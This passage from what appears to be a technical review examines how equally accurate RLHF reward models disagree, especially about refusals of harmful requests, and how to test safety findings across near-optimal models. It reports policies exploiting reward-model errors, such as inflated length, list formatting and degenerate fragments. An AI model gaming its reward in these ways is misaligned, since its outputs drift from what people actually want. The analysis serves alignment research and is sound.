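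The main difficulty for a neural network is the size of F. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) restricts the approximation to about 6 million adapter parameters and leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, but the full matrix would still have 36 trillion entries. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of F from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies this approach to reward models. On other tasks, Samplawski and colleagues found that the approach performed inconsistently and that its memory use grew steeply with the size of the base model.

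Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, avoid most of these approximations by treating only the last layer as uncertain. That layer has about 512 parameters in their reward model, which is built from a 70-million-parameter language model, so they can compute its matrix of second derivatives exactly.

RewardUQ omits the factor p(1 − p) from this matrix to save computation. The factor weights each comparison by how close its predicted outcome is to even. Since it is never more than a quarter, omitting it makes the data look at least four times as informative as they are. In the worked example, the curvature for w_s would be 4 instead of 0.75, and about 99% of draws would reward safety instead of 83%. The error matters less in RewardUQ, which uses the matrix to set confidence bounds with an adjustable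 width. A developer who draws reward models from the distribution should put the factor back.

### Markov chain sampling of the last layer

Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample the last layer's weights without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown et al., 2020) does this with a method called Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX trains a network on ranked demonstrations of Atari games, freezes every layer except the last, and stores the features that the frozen layers compute. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications and additions.

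Each step proposes a small random change to the weights. With a flat prior, the chain always accepts a change that lowers the summed loss, and one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ). In the worked example, a jump from the optimum to w_s = 0 raises the loss by 0.52, so the chain accepts it 59% of the time, compared with 16% for a jump from the optimum to w_s = −0.9. Over many steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

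Brown and colleagues drew 200,000 reward functions this way. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, reports that a laptop could draw tens of thousands in minutes. Policies trained with Bayesian REX did better on three of five games than policies trained with a single best-fitting reward function. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that the sampled rewards were good enough to use.

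A small change to the acceptance rule would make the chain sample from the near-optimal set: accept every proposal within the tolerance and reject all others. If each move is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, a long enough run samples the last-layer weights uniformly from that set. The samples would still miss every disagreement between reward models that requires different features.

### Comparing the methods on reward models

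RewardUQ, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It covers four methods:

- 20 heads on a frozen base model;
- eight adapters of rank 16;
- 20 dropout masks on a model trained by direct preference optimisation;
- a single linear head with a Laplace approximation.

The base models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been further trained to score responses, using about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout take more compute to run, so the researchers tested those methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They chose the settings using UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons. They also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated every model on RewardBench.

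Each method gives every response a score and an interval around it. RewardUQ counts a prediction as correct if the preferred response has the higher score, and as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. A combined ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. Separate calibration measures compare the predicted probabilities, and the bounds on them, with how often annotators preferred each response.

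The Laplace head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice and size of the base model mattered most. Methods that freeze the base model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, and did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from a general language model. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with an average error in predicted probabilities typically below 0.10.

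These results are useful for choosing an uncertainty estimate, but they don't show which method best samples the near-optimal set. If a method gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of those and about five of its errors, its ranking score is 0.34. If its members disagreed so widely that every pair of intervals overlapped, the score would be zero, even if each member fitted the labels well. Yet a developer running a safety test could need to see that wider spread.

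Every head trained on a Skywork base model inherits what the base learned from 26 million other comparisons. This probably makes the heads more accurate, but it may also make them agree on questions that the developer's own preference data leave open.

### Why the draws are not a uniform sample

The share of sampled reward models that pass a safety test does not estimate the share of the near-optimal set that would pass, because training tends to reach some good solutions far more often than others. Apicella and colleagues accordingly describe their pools as containing only the near-optimal networks that their training procedures can reach. The Laplace approximation covers only the low-loss region around one fitted optimum, so it cannot find a separate region where equally good models behave differently. Ensembles of adapters or heads share one base model, and dropout samples all come from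 one complete set of weights.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem, which gets worse as the number of parameters grows. If the data constrain all 512 weights of a last layer, a Laplace draw has an average excess loss of 512/2 = 256, so almost every draw would exceed a tolerance of 1.92. Raising the tolerance to 283, the joint 95% threshold for 512 weights, would admit most draws, but also a model with w_s = −20, which assigns almost no probability to the three choices in which annotators preferred the safer response.

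Even a perfectly uniform sample could miss the failures. Suppose w_s is one of 512 weights, the others have nothing to do with safety, and the loss is exactly quadratic. At a tolerance of 1.92, the set extends 2.26 to either side of w_s = 1.10, so it includes models that penalise safety. But in 512 dimensions, nearly all of the set's volume lies where each weight is close to its central value. The standard deviation of w_s in a uniform sample would be only about 0.1, so the chance of drawing a negative value would be far below one in a trillion. A developer could test millions of models without finding one that fails.

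### Searching for disagreement directly

Adversarial weight perturbation searches directly for models with extreme predictions instead of relying on random sampling to find them. Hsu and Calmon used it in *Rashomon Capacity* to explore near-optimal classifiers. For each example and each class, the method starts from the trained network and adjusts its weights to make that class as probable as possible while keeping the loss within the tolerance. The amount of computation grows with both the number of examples and the number of classes, so Hsu and colleagues proposed dropout as a faster alternative.

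A version for reward models would have to maximise the difference between two scores, because a search that maximised the refusal's score alone could raise the prompt's constant without limit. For each test pair, the developer would run one search to put the refusal's score as far above the harmful answer's as the tolerance allows, and another to put it as far below. A benchmark of 450 pairs would need 900 searches.

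In the worked example, the two searches would find the models that give the refusal a 96% and a 12% chance of winning. Adding 510 weights unrelated to safety would not affect those results, because the searches would not change those weights. In a real network, a search can stop before it reaches the extreme, so finding no reversal doesn't prove that none exists. If a search does find a reversal, and the model it found passes the loss check, the safety conclusion does not hold across the near-optimal set.

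Ordinary training may almost never produce that model. Training with new seeds is a better guide to how the next run might turn out, but a developer needs the search to find out whether the preference labels themselves support the conclusion.

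## What equally accurate reward models agree and disagree about

Reward models that predict annotators' choices equally well can still score unfamiliar responses very differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem across machine learning. Repeated runs of an underspecified training process give models that perform similarly on data like the training data but differently on other data. Researchers have measured disagreement among reward models about the quality of responses, the values those responses express, and safety, but only the disagreement about safety bears directly on a safety conclusion.

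### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues tested for underspecification by repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

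Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, the models learned from labels on individual examples to judge whether news summaries were factually consistent with their sources.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 69.2% on assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A developer comparing accuracies would have had little reason to choose one over another, though similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that all of them would pass a check on summed loss.

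The choice mattered once the models began selecting responses. The table gives the share of prompts for which two of the largest reward models picked the same response:

| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining run | Summaries, different pretraining runs | Assistant replies, same pretraining run | Assistant replies, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
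| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

With 16 responses to choose from, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks. Two random picks would match 6% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Larger models did not agree more, and on summaries, agreement between models from the same pretraining run fell from 70% at the smallest size to 57% at the largest.

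Two models can pick different responses because they disagree sharply or because several responses are nearly tied, and their scores help to show which. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run scored the pick 1.96 points higher, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points higher. About three quarters of the apparent gain was therefore common to all the models, and the rest depended on which model made the pick.

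The gap between 1.96 and 1.68 suggests that models from the same pretraining run overrate many of the same responses.

### Optimisation widens the disagreement

RLHF moves a policy towards responses that its reward model overrates. Other reward models fitted to the same comparisons may not overrate those responses, so the reward models should disagree more as training continues.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked summaries during RLHF on the summarisation task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and compared the models' rankings. The average rank correlation fell during training, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was much lower between models from different pretraining runs than between models that shared one.

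A safety check on stored responses can therefore understate how much reward models disagree about the finished policy's outputs. A second reward model helps only if its errors differ from the first's. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, optimised a policy against one and scored the result with the other. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. The experiment may have understated the problem, because both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data.

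### Values inherited from the base model

Changing the pretraining seed introduces only random differences between base models. Base models from different companies also differ in design and training text, and some of these differences remain in the reward models built on them.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten high-ranking reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ranked possible answers by score. The answers came from a dictionary in which psychologists had marked words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and for communion, such as "love" and "friends".

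When ranking answers for the best thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and extended to the top of the rankings, where the scores would most influence a policy. On average, the ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

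Several developers had trained the ten models, so differences in preference data could in principle explain this. But earlier work by some of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

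Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. Rearranging the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the reward in terms of the starting policy π₀ and the trained policy π:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x),

so for any two language models there is an implied reward that would turn one into the other. In practice, words that neither model would ever produce can have the largest ratios. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models:

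score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the word's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. A word that goes from one chance in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of almost zero. One that goes from 10% to 50% has a log ratio of only 1.6 but a score of 0.48.

With a small Gemma model as the first model and a small Llama model as the second, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models tested, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The pretrained versions of the two small models, before instruction tuning, already showed the same difference in how they ranked agency and communion words.

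To test whether preference data would remove the difference, the team trained new reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed over the first four snapshots, taken 1,000 steps apart, and then levelled off without closing. The team also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap, but reducing it substantially seemed to take at least about 100,000 comparisons.

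Even that amount was not always enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma version, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. A clear gap also remained between Gemma and Llama versions of another developer's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

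A likely explanation is that few comparisons in ordinary preference data depend on whether freedom matters more than love. Where the labels don't cover a question, training does little to change what the base model already contains. The controlled runs used fixed seeds, so they can't show how much the gap would vary between repeated runs. But the ten leaderboard models came from several developers, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the pattern.

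A developer who wants to sample near-optimal reward models should therefore use several base models.

### Disagreement about refusals

A reward model that ranks "love" above "freedom" could score refusals either above or below harmful answers. The controlled training runs that Malik and colleagues did for RewardBench 2 provide more direct evidence about safety. Each safety question in the benchmark has one refusal and three compliant responses, and a reward model gets it wrong by scoring a compliant response highest. One prompt, for example, asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun.

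The researchers trained reward models on five language models of similar size, using two preference datasets separately and together. The Tulu dataset has about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has about 80,000 from existing collections. The table shows the best run for each combination:

| Base model | Safety accuracy, Tulu data | Safety accuracy, Skywork data | Safety accuracy, both | Average over all six subjects, both |
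|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 68.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after direct preference optimisation | 81.3% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 68.7% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 81.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 68.7% |

With both datasets, the overall averages of the Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models differed by half a point, but their safety scores differed by almost ten. The Qwen-based model scored lower on safety and higher in other areas, such as mathematics (71.6% against 61.7%). A developer who chose by overall average would have picked the model that more often scored compliance above refusal.

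The two safety accuracies also limit how often the models could have disagreed. On at least 44 of the 450 safety prompts, the Llama-based model ranked the refusal first and the Qwen-based model ranked a compliant response first. The most they could have disagreed on is about 138, if they never failed on the same prompt.

These figures come from the best of several runs, so the rows may differ in the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the seed, which could explain some of the ten-point gap. But the Qwen-based model had the lowest safety accuracy with all three sets of training data, which suggests that the base model caused at least part of the gap. The benchmark averages also don't show how closely each model fitted the preference labels, so the two models may not both belong to a strict near-optimal set.

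Differences in pretraining cannot explain all the variation in the table. The Llama and Tulu models all start from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, yet reward models built on them and trained on the Tulu data differed by up to 5.6 points on safety. The choice of preference data mattered about as much, since training on Skywork data instead of Tulu data raised safety accuracy by five to nine points for every base model.

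Reward models can also disagree when they share the same base model, data and settings. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten identically configured reward models varied on RewardBench, including its safety subset. They first trained one complete reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using about 50,000 comparisons from a mix of datasets that included safety data. They then froze everything except the output layer and trained ten versions of that layer in parallel, each with its own 2,048 weights.

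The scores still varied widely. For each preferred response, Banerjee and colleagues calculated the variance of the ten scores. The median variance was above 3.81 in all four subsets (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points.

The difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied substantially between heads, so arbitrary constants do not explain this spread.

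The variance alone doesn't show how often the heads disagreed about which response was better, because that also depends on how far apart the two responses' scores are on average. Suppose the difference between the two scores varies across heads in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. About 2% of heads will reverse the order if the preferred response leads by four points on average, and about 31% will if it leads by one. The published variances show that scores on safety prompts are unstable, but not how many safety conclusions would change.

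Part of the spread may also reflect unfinished training. With the features frozen, the loss has a single lowest point, as in the worked example, so fully trained heads would all agree. These heads trained for only half a pass over the data at a low learning rate, so they may have kept much of their random starting weights. Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to make policy training more cautious, but a safety tester would need to check each head's loss before counting it as a near-optimal reward model.

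### Errors that all the models share

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used each ensemble's average score to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the picks with ordinary outputs from the starting policy. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% for those whose members had different pretraining seeds. For assistant replies, picked from 32 candidates, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, in the same order.

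The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it might have shared their mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that had not seen that data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models, although the difference between the two kinds was not statistically significant on assistant replies. PaLM 2's evaluations also showed more cases in which a policy got worse as RLHF moved it further from its starting point. The first judge had apparently missed some of this decline because it was trained on the same labels.

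Looking through the outputs of the trained policies, the researchers found five habits that ensembles did not prevent:

- The assistant answered in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about 50% for policies trained with three of the five reward models and for the policy trained with the whole ensemble.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long under the ensemble.
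- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- These news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Some of these habits began as weak patterns in the labels. Annotators slightly favoured longer Reddit summaries, and optimisation turned that preference into a large change in behaviour. Lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Something other than a simple preference for lists in the labels must have led three separately pretrained models to reward them.

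Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss such errors because they tend to disagree about borderline cases near the training data but show too little uncertainty about responses far from it. Optimisation can push a policy into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect dropout to have the same weakness.

The worked example can reproduce this failure. Suppose the safer response in all four safety comparisons also begins with an apology, and the model has a third weight, w_a, for apologies. The labels then determine only the sum w_s + w_a, which is 1.10 at the optimum. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so if both start near zero, both finish near 0.55. Retraining with new seeds therefore gives almost the same weights.

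Now compare a blunt refusal with a harmful answer that opens with an apology. As before, the harmful answer is one unit more helpful and one unit less safe. The refusal's lead is

w_s − w_a − w_h = 0.55 − 0.55 − 0.99 = −0.99,

so every member of the ensemble scores the harmful answer higher. But a model with w_s = 1.50 and w_a = −0.40 fits all 104 labels exactly as well, and it puts the refusal ahead by 0.91. The ensemble is unanimous only because its members all learned in the same way.

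The base model can change how training divides the credit between an apology and safety. If its features represent an apology twice as strongly as a difference in safety, gradient descent gives the apology 0.88 of the 1.10 points and safety 0.22. A base model with the opposite emphasis would reverse those shares. This may be one way reward models inherit values from their base models, even when they fit the same labels equally well.

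Agreement across a sample of reward models is weak evidence that a safety conclusion holds for every model that fits the preference data about equally well, and weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. Even checking all of those models can't correct a mistake in the labels. For example, annotators favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave a US hotline number, so any reward model that fits their labels well is likely to score such replies higher, even for users in other countries.

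## How to test whether a safety finding holds across the near-optimal set

A developer who reports that refusals score higher than harmful answers could mean any of three things. The finding may hold at the fitted optimum, for most of the posterior, or for every near-optimal model. In the worked example, the answer depends on which claim the developer makes:

| Claim | Safety is rewarded | The refusal scores higher |
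|---|---|---|
| Holds at the fitted optimum | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the posterior where it holds | 81% | 41% |
| Holds for every model within 0.5 of the lowest loss | Yes | No |
| Holds for every model within 1.92 of the lowest loss | No | No |

The posterior here is the ABC sample that treated every win rate for the safer response as equally likely.

The claim to test depends on how the finding will be used. A developer who will use one particular reward model needs the finding to hold for that model. A developer who expects to retrain the model needs to know how often new versions would pass the same safety test. A researcher who says that training on a preference dataset makes models refuse is making a claim about the data, so the finding should hold for every reward model that fits the data.

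### A procedure for testing the set

1. Fix the model class, the tolerance and a numerical test of the finding before looking at any results.
2. Draw reward models from the class by a stated method.
3. Compute each draw's summed loss on the preference data, and discard the draws outside the tolerance.
4. Apply the test to every remaining model.
5. Report the lowest and highest results, the share of models that pass, and the number discarded.

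Making these choices before running the test matters because small changes to them can reverse the result. In the worked example, every model within a tolerance of 0.5 rewards safety, but at 0.6 at least one does not, so a developer who chose the tolerance after seeing the results could get either answer. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) guard against this by using one part of their data to choose the model class, a reference model and the tolerance, and the other part to measure what the near-optimal models have in common.

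The numerical test expresses the finding as a number and a threshold. For one pair of responses, the number can be the refusal's score minus the harmful answer's, with a threshold of zero. For a benchmark, the developer might require the refusal to come first on at least 90% of prompts. Reward models can all meet that threshold and still disagree on many prompts. Suppose ten reward models each fail on 5% of the prompts, with no overlap. All ten pass, but on half the prompts one of them scores a harmful answer highest. If the finding is about particular prompts, the developer should test each prompt separately.

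If a developer samples uniformly from the worked example's near-optimal set at a tolerance of 1.92, about 60% of the draws score the refusal higher. The ABC posterior put that share at 41% from the same labels, so the share means little unless the report also names the sampling method. Across the whole set, the refusal's lead ranges from −2.0 to 3.1 points. A finite sample usually shows a narrower range because it rarely includes the extremes.

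### Findings about policies

To test a claim about policies, the developer must optimise a separate policy against each sampled reward model. Rescoring one policy's outputs with the other reward models doesn't show what policies trained against those models would write, because each policy drifts towards the responses that its own reward model overrates.

Training one policy on the average of the draws also can't show whether a safety finding holds across them, because averaging hides how much they differ. In the ABC sample, the average w_s is 0.83, so the refusal scores 0.16 points below the harmful answer. RLHF with β = 0.05 would then cut the refusal rate from 1% to about 0.04%. If the developer trained a policy on each draw instead, about 32% of the policies would refuse more than half the time, and 59% would refuse less often than the starting policy.

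Training a separate policy for each draw takes a lot of compute. The summarisation project used 320 GPU-days per policy, so 60 draws would take almost 53 GPU-years. Best-of-n selection needs much less, because every draw can score the same responses. With 16 responses to each of 450 prompts, the developer generates 7,200 responses once and scores them with all 60 reward models, for a total of 432,000 scores. But best-of-n may not show what stronger optimisation would do. In the worked example, best-of-16 can't raise the refusal rate above 15% with any reward model, while RLHF can raise it to nearly 100%.

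Policies also vary for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that language models often switch between refusing and complying when they answer the same prompt again. The average flip rate was 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least random sampling. Results also vary between training runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five training procedures on three language models with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of a political agreement score across seeds was typically between 0.012 and 0.076. Because this noise could look like disagreement between reward models, a tester should sample several responses to each prompt and train more than one policy against at least some of the reward models.

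In a small enough environment, a tester can remove the sampling noise entirely. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained policies on the same expert data with different seeds. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to compute the exact probability that each policy met a requirement. Policies that write text still need repeated sampling, because no one can list every conversation a language model might have.

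### What a sample can prove

Suppose a share v of the models that a sampler would produce violate the finding. The chance that n independent draws include no violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

| Independent draws, all passing | Upper limit on the violating share |
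|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A small ensemble is weak evidence that a safety finding holds across the near-optimal set. About 19% of the models in the ABC sample don't reward safety, yet five models drawn at random from it would all reward safety 35% of the time, and ten would all do so 13% of the time.

Published checks on language models often use samples of this size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning makes models more harmful by training five copies for each combination of base model and dataset. It reports the lowest and highest harmfulness scores among the five, and harmfulness rose in every case. That consistency across combinations is good evidence of a general pattern. But for any one combination, an increase in all five copies can't rule out that harmfulness fails to rise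 in up to 45% of training runs.

The limit assumes that draws are independent. Successive steps of a Markov chain aren't, and reward models that share a pretraining run may not be. Eisenstein and colleagues had 25 reward models for each task and size, but from only five pretraining runs. If a finding depends mainly on pretraining, 25 passes count as about five, and the limit rises from 11% to 45%. Little is known about how much refusals depend on the pretraining seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of repeated pretraining runs included no model trained to refuse.

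The limit also applies only to the models the sampler produces, which can differ greatly from the near-optimal set. Sixty clean draws from new fine-tuning seeds suggest that the next run will probably pass. They don't show that fewer than 5% of near-optimal models fail, and they can't show that none do. But if even one draw fails the test and its loss is within the tolerance, the finding doesn't hold for every near-optimal model.

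### Searching for a model that violates the finding

The alternative to sampling is to search for the worst case directly, as adversarial weight perturbation does. In the worked example, this means making the refusal's lead, w_s − w_h, as small as possible while the loss stays within the tolerance. One way is to add a term to the training loss,

L(w) + t × (w_s − w_h),

and retrain with larger and larger values of t. The extra term pushes the refusal's lead down, and the original loss resists.

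| t | w_h | w_s | Refusal's lead | Increase in summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0 | −1.05 | 0.55 |
| 1.85 | 1.09 | −0.91 | −2.00 | 1.92 |

The last row is the worst model within the tolerance, and it gives the refusal a 12% chance of winning. This result is exact because the loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For a neural reward model, the developer could fine-tune on the original comparisons with a similar extra loss term, starting from several base models.

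Fisher and colleagues use the same idea to measure how much near-optimal models rely on a particular variable. They define a model's reliance on a variable as its expected loss when that variable is scrambled, divided by its normal expected loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio, from lowest to highest, across the near-optimal set.

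They applied it to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose formula is secret. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they looked for models that predict the COMPAS score. They used 500 of the records to choose the model class, the reference model and a tolerance of about 10% of the loss, then used the other 2,873 to measure reliance.

| Variables scrambled | Reference model | Range across near-optimal models | 95% interval for the range |
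|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Race and sex seem to hardly matter if we look only at the reference model, since scrambling them raises its loss by 9%. For another model that fits almost as well, scrambling them could raise the loss by up to 56%. The broader finding that the second group of variables matters more still holds, because the two groups' ranges don't overlap. Their 95% intervals do overlap slightly, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

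Reliance is only one property that such a search can measure. Fisher and colleagues prove a general result that also covers, for example, a model's prediction for a single case. It starts by widening the tolerance on the average loss by

2B × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of data points and B is the most that a near-optimal model's loss on one point can differ from the reference model's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the range across this wider set covers every model that would be near-optimal on unlimited data. The guarantee doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, but it needs a lot of data. With 104 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and B set to only 1, the extra tolerance is 0.27 per comparison. The tolerance of 1.92 on the summed loss is only 0.018 per comparison, so both findings in the worked example would fail by a wide margin.

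If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the dataset is large, a much smaller tolerance is enough. Coker and colleagues showed in 2018, as Fisher and colleagues note, that the range across the near-optimal set then matches a profile likelihood interval, a standard kind of confidence interval. For a single finding at 95% confidence, the tolerance is 1.92. The usual theory behind this number assumes that the data determine every parameter, so it is only a rough guide for neural networks.

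A search may also find a reward model that fits the training comparisons well only because it overfits them, so the developer should check the model's loss on held-out comparisons too. The held-out set needs enough safety comparisons to reveal a poor fit.

For neural networks, computing the exact range remains an open problem. Fisher and colleagues suggest that approximate searches can still help, because the true range must be at least as wide as the range across the near-optimal models found. Worst-case guarantees for the whole set need further assumptions.

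### Inferring a distribution over objectives

No published study appears to have tested a safety finding on reward models sampled from a near-optimal set. Banerjee and colleagues came close by scoring safety responses with ten heads. They reported how much the scores varied but didn't report how many heads ranked each refusal first. Two recent audits supply parts of the procedure.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior over reward functions from a language model's behaviour. They took six small base models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained an "expert" version of each by RLHF to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The original and expert versions then continued the same prompts. The method treated the expert's continuation as the preferred response and inferred which reward functions would explain these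 preferences.

The candidate rewards were weighted sums of features from the frozen language model. Bou and colleagues combined a normal prior on the weights with the Bradley-Terry likelihood and approximated the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round, and its predictions became more accurate and better calibrated. The researchers then trained policies with PPO, using the average of the posterior as the reward. With the posterior from the first round, the policy learned to exploit the reward and produced broken fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from later rounds, the policies wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier.

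These results show that a poorly determined reward can ruin a policy and that more data can fix the problem. Bou and colleagues trained on the posterior's average rather than on separate draws, so their results don't show whether a finding holds across the posterior. Some rewards in the later posteriors might still have produced bad policies. The experiments also covered only toxicity and used a classifier in place of human judgment.

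The narrowing posterior is weaker evidence than it seems. With the likelihood Bou and colleagues use, every comparison adds curvature regardless of which response won, so extra data can't widen the best normal approximation. This undermines their suggestion that a widening posterior would reveal conflicting data. Suppose a developer adds four safety comparisons to the worked example, and the safer response wins only one. The new labels contradict the old ones and w_s falls to 0, but the curvature rises from 0.75 to 2, so the distribution narrows.

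Using a separate distribution for each weight can also hide the ambiguity that an auditor is looking for. In the earlier case where every safer response begins with an apology, the labels determine only the sum w_s + w_a. With a weak prior that gives each weight a standard deviation of 10, the Laplace approximation gives w_s a standard deviation of about 7, because a high w_s can offset a low w_a. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives w_s a standard deviation of only about 1.15. An auditor who drew reward models from it would rarely see models that give apologies most of the credit or penalise them heavily.

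Bou and colleagues also tested whether the posterior can be used to detect unfamiliar text. The variance of the reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. The variance is a helpful warning signal, but the correlation partly follows from the method. With independent weights, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, so it tends to grow as a response moves away from the average.

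### Changing the inputs instead of the reward model

The second audit keeps the reward model fixed and changes the text it scores. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply ten kinds of change to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding length or translating the text.

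For each pair, the researchers calculate the probability the reward model gives the preferred response, before and after the change. They divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses.

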